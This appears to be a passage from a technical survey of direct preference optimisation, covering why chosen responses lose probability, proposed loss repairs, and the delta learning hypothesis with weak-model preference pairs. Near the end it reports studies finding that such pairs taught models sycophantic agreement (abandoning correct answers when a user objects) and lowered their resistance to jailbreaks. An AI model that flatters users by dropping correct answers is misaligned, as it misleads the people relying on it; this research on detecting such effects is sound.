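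*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added the same kind of term to another iterative method, and the model got worse even though it gave the chosen responses more probability. At step 200 of the third round, the chosen responses had a log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, and the rejected responses had −222 with it and −350 without it. According to the paper, the term may have made the model's output distribution collapse.

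An SFT term keeps pushing even when the chosen response is already more likely than it was in the reference model. A penalty for falling below the reference can fade out instead. Pal and colleagues' DPOP adds such a penalty inside the DPO comparison. Shi and colleagues used a separate term alongside a different preference loss:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,1-u}\right), \qquad u = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}$$

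This adds $\sigma(1-u)$ to the chosen response's weight, before scaling. The added amount is almost 1 if the response's log-probability has fallen by 5, 0.73 if it hasn't changed, and only 0.02 if it has risen by 5.

### Easing the push on the rejected response

A developer can also raise the ratio by lowering $w^-$. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's term by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

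$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - f\,\hat r(y^-)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is again the implicit reward. The ratio is then $1/f$. Yang and colleagues proved that, over one step, this changes the chosen log-probability relative to DPO in proportion to $(1-f)\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$. They measured the inner product for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and found it positive for 71.4% of pairs. For the rest, reducing the weight on the rejected response makes the chosen log-probability rise less than it would under DPO.

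The same change usually makes the model worse at separating the two responses, so the DPO-Shift paper recommends an $f$ close to 1. It reports better scores than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. But in Mouiche and Bahi's runs on Pythia-410M, DPO-Shift barely reduced the fall in the chosen response's probability, which suggests that a mild fixed discount may have little effect.

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the discount to the rejected response's weight only when the margin between the two implicit rewards exceeds a target, which grows with the length of the responses. Suppose the target is 2 and the implicit rewards are +0.5 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The margin is 3.5, so the method sets the discount to $(0.5-2)/(-3) = 0.5$. If the rejected reward were −1, the margin would be only 1.5, and the rejected response would keep its full weight.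 Huang and colleagues developed the method for models that also read images, and they report that it reverses the fall in the chosen reward.

Length normalisation also changes the ratio. SimPO, a widely used variant, compares the average log-probability per token, drops the reference model and requires the chosen response's average to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. Its ratio is the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. In the birdhouse pair, the rejected response has 425 tokens and the chosen one has 210, so the ratio is about 2. When the two responses are equally long, the ratio is 1, as in DPO, so length normalisation alone can't stop a chosen refusal from losing probability when the rejected response is an equally long refusal.

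### Setting the two weights separately

Some losses don't use a shared margin. In DIL-BCE, for example, $w^+$ depends only on how far the chosen response has moved from the reference model, and $w^-$ only on how far the rejected one has. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5, its weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.007. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the same fall would reduce both weights by only about a quarter.

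Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, works with any of these losses. It rescales the two weights during training to keep their ratio close to $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$, which is 1.5 in the example and is the middle of the permitted range on a logarithmic scale. Because they estimate the gradient lengths from the output layer alone, training Mistral-7B took only slightly longer, about 11.4 hours instead of 11. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

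| Loss | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, calibrated | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

The two big gains came where plain DPO had lowered scores to about the level of guessing. It left Mistral-7B with 22.70 on ARC, a science test with mostly four options per question, and 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Yet the same model scored 37.60 on GSM8K's mathematics problems, as high as the models whose scores had not collapsed, which would be odd if it had really lost its abilities. A fault in how it answered multiple-choice questions might explain part of the gap.

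Separate weights don't guarantee stable training, since DDRO also has them and still broke down on Mistral-7B. Once calibration had stabilized training, the choice of loss hardly mattered on that model, where all seven losses that Chen and colleagues tried ended between 36.20 and 36.44.

### A different divergence from the reference model

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the fault in the reinforcement-learning problem from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. That problem includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In its general form, the penalty is the average of some function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses, where $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each response. DPO corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$.

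The penalty is supposed to cover every possible response. Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the optimal ratio of each covered response's new probability to its original one is at or below the point where $f$ is smallest, provided that some response outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward. For $t\log t$ that point is $1/e$, so the weaker penalty allows training to cut the chosen response to 37% of its original probability or less.

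They therefore propose a function with its minimum at 1, $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which leads to the SquaredPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{t^+}\log t^+ - \frac{\beta}{t^-}\log t^-\right)$$

SquaredPO is DPO with a $\beta$ that changes for each response. If the chosen response loses half its probability, its $\beta$ doubles. The rejected response's $\beta$ grows in the same way, so the loss flattens out much sooner. If $\beta$ starts at 0.01, the chosen response's probability stays the same, and the rejected response's log-probability falls by 6, SquaredPO's loss drops practically to zero. DPO's loss only drops from 0.693 to 0.664, so it still pushes nearly as hard as before.

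Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the untrained model.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its win rate hardly rose above 50%, so it was not much better than no preference training. Pipano and colleagues used settings that suit DPO and didn't tune them for SquaredPO. The chosen responses still lost probability, though less than under DPO. Of those that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The researchers concede that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to resist displacement but may not be sufficient.

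### Why some fall is to be expected

All these repairs assume that a higher probability for the chosen response makes a better model. *From r to Q* gives a reason to doubt this. Take the average change in log-probability over responses drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

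The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, so the average must fall as soon as training changes the model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average is then −0.30, even though the third answer has become four times as likely, because that answer has a weight of only 0.1.

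This average is over the reference model's responses, so it applies to the chosen responses only to the extent that SFT has fit the model to them. If the fit were perfect, a change to the loss that stopped the fall entirely would also stop the model from learning anything. In practice the fit is imperfect, so the probability of the chosen responses can rise. The argument also doesn't limit how far their probability can fall, since the KL divergence can be large, or show whether the lost probability goes to better or worse answers. *From r to Q* warns that when the probability of the chosen responses falls, DPO favours responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting.

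The paper's experiment with Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR fits the argument. After SFT, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries declined during DPO. Without SFT, the rewards showed little trend, and the chosen rewards stayed above zero. Razin and colleagues' one-token runs also skipped SFT, and they show that this result doesn't always hold.

### Better answers at middling probabilities

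Shi and colleagues' over-optimisation study tests the assumption more directly. For two Cohere models, they tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and plotted the win rate against the average log-probability of the chosen responses. For both models, a curve with a single bend fitted the points with about 25% less error than a straight line. The best win rates often lay in the middle range rather than where the chosen responses were most likely and the rejected ones least likely.

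This is a correlation across training runs in which the settings and number of steps also changed, so the study can't show that lowering the chosen probability by itself improves answers. Shi and colleagues did vary the weight of an SFT term in DPO while holding $\beta$ fixed. The win rate hardly changed when the term had little effect on the probabilities, and when the term raised them, higher probabilities could still come with worse answers.

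Shi and colleagues also found two signs that the fall has gone too far, both in the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. Early in DPO training, these probabilities became more even, which gave the model more ways to continue and coincided with better answers. Later they became less even again, as the model began to favour a few tokens that were often not those of the chosen response, and win rates tended to drop at about the same time. The second sign appeared with the hinge loss, where the ten tokens lost probability as a group, so the model picked unusual tokens more often. They suggest stopping training when either sign appears, which requires no judge.

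### A steady chosen reward and a lost skill

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) examined what happens when a repair does hold up the chosen response. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents that companies file with the US financial regulator, using a loss that combined two repairs, length normalisation and an SFT term with a weight of 0.5. Each of the eight runs lasted 180 steps and trained only a small set of parameters added to 8 of the model's 32 layers.

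The data consisted of 647 pairs. In 447 of them, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without the numbers and dates. The other 200 paired a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool.

Yuan measured reward as the average change in log-probability per token, relative to the reference model. At the checkpoints, the chosen reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected reward fell to −14.2, which means the average rejected token had become over a million times less likely. Part of this drop comes from the compressed, 4-bit version of the model that Yuan used for training. With the same trained parameters on the uncompressed model, the margin between chosen and rejected rewards was less than half as large, though the chosen reward again ended close to zero.

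Yuan then tested three skills with 160 questions each. The last column shows how far the log-probability per token of the correct test answers fell on the uncompressed model.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Correct answers' log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: copy out a company's stock symbol, a section and a date | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −0.15 |
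| JSON: write a structured tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Router: sort a question into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −1.47 |

The SFT term protected the responses it was trained on, but not the correct answers to other prompts. The router lost 17 to 45 points, depending on the run, but a developer watching only the chosen reward would have seen nothing wrong.

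The router had already lost 8.6 points after 20 steps, when the margin was still below 1. The steepest drop came as the margin grew from 1 to 3. At that point almost a fifth of its outputs weren't valid labels, and some were made-up labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invalid labels then became rarer, but valid but wrong labels kept becoming more common, reaching 26% of all outputs.

Yuan didn't do a run without the SFT term, so we can't tell whether the damage came from pushing rejected responses down, pushing chosen ones up, or the SFT term itself. Yuan suspects a clash of formats, since most pairs rewarded long prose and the router needs a single label. Another possibility is that the model simply forgot the router labels, which it had learned in its earlier SFT stage and which no preference pair used. It had learned tool calls in that stage too, but 200 preference pairs included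 them. Extraction appeared in neither stage, so that skill presumably came from the original model. Three tasks are too few to decide between these explanations.

The scoring method can also make performance appear to drop when it hasn't. When the margin was about 3, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching and 98.8% once Yuan counted "1" and "Item 1" as the same answer.

### Twenty losses compared

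Yuan's paper refers to a broader comparison, Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which suggests that the choice of loss matters little. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with plain DPO and 19 variants, five runs each. Comparing 19 variants with DPO at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19 and counted a variant as different only if $p < 0.0026$. The table shows some of the results.

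| Loss | What it changes | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Combines SFT with a preference term | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | Penalises a fall below the reference | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| CPO | SFT term, no reference model | 51.43% | +1.67 | 0.22 |
| DPO | | 49.76% | | |
| SimPO | Length normalisation, no reference model | 38.23% | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

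None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly different. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Li states that five runs were enough to detect differences of one point, but a difference of more than four points missed the threshold. The runs also weren't fully independent, because a bug fixed the order of the training data and made 12 of the 20 losses end at exactly the same value in all five runs. The two best variants both support the chosen response directly, which is expected if such repairs help, but they may have done well here because imitation suits the task. In a separate comparison on the same model, plain SFT on the dataset's solutions reached 54.36%, compared with 49.08% for DPO.

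SimPO's poor score may come from its settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and a required lead of 0.5, so the chosen response's average log-probability per token had to exceed the rejected one's by 5 to meet the target. But with the same settings on the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest at 85.82%, compared with 83.85% for DPO and 76.42% for SFT. Some of that advantage again came from format. When Li accepted answers in any format, the SFT model gained 3.9 points and SimPO's advantage shrank.

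## Weak responses that improved a stronger model

In Li's comparison, SFT on good solutions did better than DPO on the smaller model. DPO can do better when the training responses are worse than what the model already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved models by training them to prefer weak responses over even weaker ones, although imitating the same weak responses made the models worse.

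They started from UltraFeedback and removed every response generated by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
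| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO's gain on the larger model is only 0.6 points, but SFT on the same chosen responses cost that model 7.8.

Geng and colleagues explain this with the delta learning hypothesis, which says that a model can learn from the quality gap (the "delta") between two responses even if neither is better than its own. More exactly, they propose that in some natural preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model already produces, so SFT on it doesn't help, but preference training on the pair still raises the model above the chosen response's quality. The hypothesis doesn't specify which pairs have this property.

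### Three headings over two

For a controlled test, Geng and colleagues chose a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings in chosen | Headings in rejected | Headings the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
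| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings made the model write fewer headings. DPO with the same responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected made it write far more. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the increase came from the difference between the responses and not from DPO itself.

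By the time it reached 81.1, the model was turning nearly every word into a heading, which nobody would want. Training the model to prefer a response with three headings over one with two teaches it to add headings but not when to stop, and no response in the data had too many. A developer might not notice the same overshoot in a trait that is harder to measure than the number of headings.

Geng and colleagues then tested quality in general. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and used its answers as the chosen responses and the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers as the rejected ones, so no chosen response could be better than what the model already wrote. DPO raised the model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while DPO with the labels swapped lowered it to 63.2 and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. These changes are small.

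### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. The correct label is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector that the model has to find. A model is also a vector, $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between the two:

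$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta, \theta^*)$$

Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every input, and a student learns to prefer the first teacher's label $y_c$ over the second teacher's label $y_r$. For one input, the student moves in the direction $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. This is zero whenever the teachers agree, so mistakes that both of them make on the same input cancel out. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves along

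$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however bad both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and pushes the student sideways. Training improves the student, at least at first, if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$

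Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine, $e_0$ is the part of the student's vector (scaled to length 1) that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_v$ is the part of $v$ that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The second term does harm only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

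The same formulas show how much the student can gain and what happens if training goes on too long. Suppose the student's errors are perpendicular to those of both teachers.

| Teachers' errors | Student's best accuracy | Accuracy after endless training |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to each other | 80.2% | 57% |
| In the same direction | 87.4% | 85% |

If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the 80% student gains very little, and if training continues forever it ends up worse than either teacher. If their errors point the same way, most of the error cancels in $v$ and the student gains much more. Related models probably make many of the same mistakes, which would be a reason to take both responses from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did.

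This classifier is far simpler than a language model. It has only two labels, so probability cannot move to a third response. The proof therefore does not cover the failure that turned "No" into "Yes".

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Tülu 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers collected responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them, which cost about \$10,000. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT. Geng and colleagues kept the same starting model and prompts but replaced all the responses. One small model wrote every chosen response, the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one, and no judge scored them. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

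| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various models | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs matched the score from training on the original preference data. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels for 80.5% of these pairs, and training with GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar score of 62.9. The recipe also matched the original preference data for OLMo-2-7B, scoring 55.0 compared with 54.8.

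These models are weaker than the student on average, but not at every skill. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.2 for the student, so the student's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better model. The Llama pairs are better evidence that weaker models' responses can help, because the larger Llama scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the student's 76.0, and training raised the student to 81.5.

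Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs to see how the chosen and rejected responses differed. Sometimes only the larger model had the right answer, and sometimes it gave more detail or showed its working. The rejected responses were also longer on average, possibly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. The model trained on these pairs may therefore have learned, in part, to avoid such repetition.

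The student can also learn faults from the gap between the paired responses. After training on the best Qwen pairs, it still refused plainly unsafe requests, but its average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pairs also lowered the score, to 82.0, although the larger Llama resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause. Blank and colleagues found that pairs of this kind can pass on sycophancy, and Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a student trained on responses from only two models also picks up those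 models' stylistic quirks.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, also improved a newer model, Qwen3-8B, using DPO on pairs of responses from weaker models. The best set of pairs raised its average score on reasoning tests by 4.7 points. For tasks that used a search engine, however, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. The researchers switched to ORPO, whose SFT component restored the share to 97%.

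### How large a gap and how good a chosen response

Geng and colleagues built a preference dataset for each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The student's score after DPO rose as the average gap between the two models' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

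DPO made the student worse in two cases, where the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected responses came from either the 32B or the 14B model. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student learned to avoid good behaviour, since both responses were much better than its own. But pairing the 32B model with the 14B model didn't make the student worse, so two strong responses aren't always harmful.

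The quality of the chosen response mattered mainly when it was low. With chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which scores 11.4 points below the student, DPO helped less than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and its gains grew as that model got better. But DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave larger gains than SFT on responses from the 72B model.

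This minimum is gradual, since even the 1.5B model's responses raised the student's average by 2.1 points. It also depends on the student, so responses good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor.

### Olmo 3's preference data

Ettinger and colleagues used the idea at scale for Olmo 3. For the version that reasons at length before answering, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. They filtered only the chosen responses, because an error in a rejected response may make the contrast more useful. Their 7-billion-parameter development model started with an average score of 70.3. The SFT on Qwen3 32B's texts lowered it to 64.5, but DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. DPO raised the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 58.8 to 66.3 and lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions,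 from 79.7 to 75.2.

Qwen3 32B, which generated these chosen responses, averaged 83.2 on the same tests, well above the student, so the responses were not weak in Geng and colleagues' sense. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that they were still worse than the data the student had already seen in SFT. The result therefore shows that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses can help where imitating the chosen ones no longer does, but it does not show that the chosen responses can come from a weaker model.

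For the version that answers directly, they first tried to update an older recipe in which a GPT model judges responses from many models. The scores below are averages across nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older data, from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a better judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
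| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Using better models and a better judge brought no improvement over the old data, probably because nearly all the responses were now good and differed too little. Deliberately making the rejected responses worse added 2 points. Combining both kinds of pairs worked best, although about two-thirds of the gain over using the Qwen3 pairs alone came from a single reasoning benchmark, BBH.

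Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 were still rising at that point. Ettinger and colleagues therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune. The peaks fit the logistic regression result, in which the student improves for a while and then starts to learn the teachers' errors.

### Pairs labelled against correctness

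In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning on mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answers. They trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on pairs from two weaker models, with s1-7B's solutions as the chosen responses and s1-3B's as the rejected ones. This helped about as much as DPO on right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, although nobody had checked the answers in the weak pairs. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

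They then kept s1-3B for the rejected responses and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Results in mathematics hardly changed, but results in science and programming, which the training data did not cover, kept improving. They also had a judge model score the quality of the reasoning, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew. For instance, the gap in how well each step followed from the last rose from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale.

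Lee and colleagues took 3,500 problems for which Nemotron-4B had written both responses and trained four versions of the student, one for each combination of right and wrong answers in the chosen and rejected responses. Most surprisingly, all four improved in mathematics, even the one trained on wrong answers chosen over right ones. The score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% in the best version, where right answers were chosen over wrong ones, and to 71.9% in the worst, where both answers were wrong. In science, the four versions were within 0.7 points of each other, and the two with wrong rejected answers did slightly better.

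Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That is plausible for pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, but less so when the chosen answer is wrong and the rejected one is right. Solutions with wrong answers presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so these pairs should train the model toward worse reasoning. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversing the labels did make the model worse. Some of the gain may therefore come from something all four versions share, such as additional training on this kind of text. Lee and colleagues also kept the best checkpoint from each run, which could produce a small apparent gain by itself.

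They had more success selecting pairs by reasoning quality. On the harder mathematics tests, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps gave results within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500. The criterion that worked most consistently was how well the steps followed from each other. But 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by this criterion were also in the top 1,000 by soundness of the overall strategy, so the experiment is a weak comparison of the two criteria.

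### The case for better chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a different conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses largely decides how well DPO works. Its main theorem describes the model that would minimise the DPO loss if training could reach any distribution over responses:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

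Here the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and $\pi_{\text{rejected}}$. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. According to the paper, a model therefore can't be expected to become much better than its chosen responses.

With other values, however, the same formula allows that. Suppose a prompt has a good, a fair and a poor answer, and the chosen responses are worse on average than the reference model's own.

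| Answer | Reference | Chosen | Rejected | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.985 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.015 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.000 |

Imitating the chosen responses would lower the probability of the good answer to 0.20. DPO would raise it, because the good answer is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises that ratio to the tenth power, which turns a factor of 2 into a factor of 1,024, so a modest difference in the data becomes an extreme preference.

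Another theorem in the paper states that a good response keeps its probability if it never appears among the candidates for the pairs. This can't be true of real networks, because they generalise from one response to others. In the heading experiment, for example, no training response had anywhere near 81 headings.

The paper also analyses the case where the chosen responses stay fixed while the current model writes the rejected ones. The downward pushes on a model's own samples cancel on average, as in the four-token example, so for small $\beta$ mainly the upward push remains and DPO becomes almost the same as SFT. Results from the same Tülu starting model are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8%. But the chosen responses in this test were the best available. If they were weaker than the student's own, the pairs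 would have a negative quality gap, and the delta learning hypothesis would predict harm too.

### Quality against gap

The paper's most direct evidence comes from six datasets that vary the chosen responses' quality and the gap separately. A reward model scored the responses, and less negative scores are better. AlpacaEval 2 results are length-controlled win rates, and the student started at 12.7%.

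| Dataset | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Worse chosen, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Better chosen, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same chosen, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Worse chosen, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was similar, while a larger gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same. Better chosen responses helped less on other tests. For example, they added 3.0 and 1.4 points on the knowledge test MMLU.

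Geng and colleagues also found that a larger gap stops helping beyond a certain size. All six gaps here may be past that point, which would explain why the gap mattered so little, though the two papers measure quality on different scales, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also includes evidence for delta learning. Pairing the second-worst of five UltraFeedback responses with the worst still raised the student's score from 12.7% to 25.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.8% to 79.3% on GSM8K. The same pairing on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, lowered its IFEval score from 74.3% to 66.5%, so weak pairs don't always help.

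The minimum-quality finding only partly reconciles the other findings. Both papers' findings imply that better chosen responses would help if the worse ones were below the student's level. But with the worst response always rejected, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 25.8% with the second-worst response as chosen to 30.9% with the second-best and 36.5% with the best. The best responses were clearly above the student's level on this test, since SFT on them alone raised its score to 35.8%. So quality may have kept helping beyond the point where Geng and colleagues saw its effect level off. They measured an average over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning, while AlpacaEval 2's judge may reward better writing style.

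Even on AlpacaEval 2, though, a model could improve without good chosen responses. Training on Geng and colleagues' pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B raised nearly the same student's score from 12.2% to 36.1%, although Qwen 3B scored only 17.8%. Geng and colleagues used over six times as many prompts, so many weak pairs may partly make up for a lack of strong ones.

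## Neutral-looking pairs that taught unwanted habits

When one model writes every chosen response and a weaker one writes every rejected response, the student can learn any difference between the two models, not just the difference in quality. Blank and colleagues found that training on such pairs made Olmo 3 more likely to drop a correct answer when a user objected, although almost none of the pairs contained an objection. Curci and colleagues found that students can also learn to tell the two models apart by their style, which lowers the loss without improving the answers.

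### Dropping a correct answer

Blank and colleagues measure what they call sycophantic agreement. They ask a model a multiple-choice question from MMLU and then object to its answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Their measure is the share of correct answers that the model then changes to wrong ones, averaged over the 11 objections. To compare all 49 models on the same 1,000 questions, they used only questions that every model first answered correctly. Most of these are easy, so the models had little reason to change their answers.

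In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Most of the other pairs use responses from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1. Blank and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each part separately.

| Training | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| Official model after SFT | 12.5% |
| Official model after DPO on all the pairs | 31.6% |
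| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs, labels swapped | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

(For the run on the Qwen3 pairs alone, the paper's text gives 35% and its detailed results give 38.1%.)

Swapping the labels almost eliminated the behaviour, but it isn't a usable fix because the student's accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. This was partly because the student had learned to write long answers and hit the length limit before naming an option.

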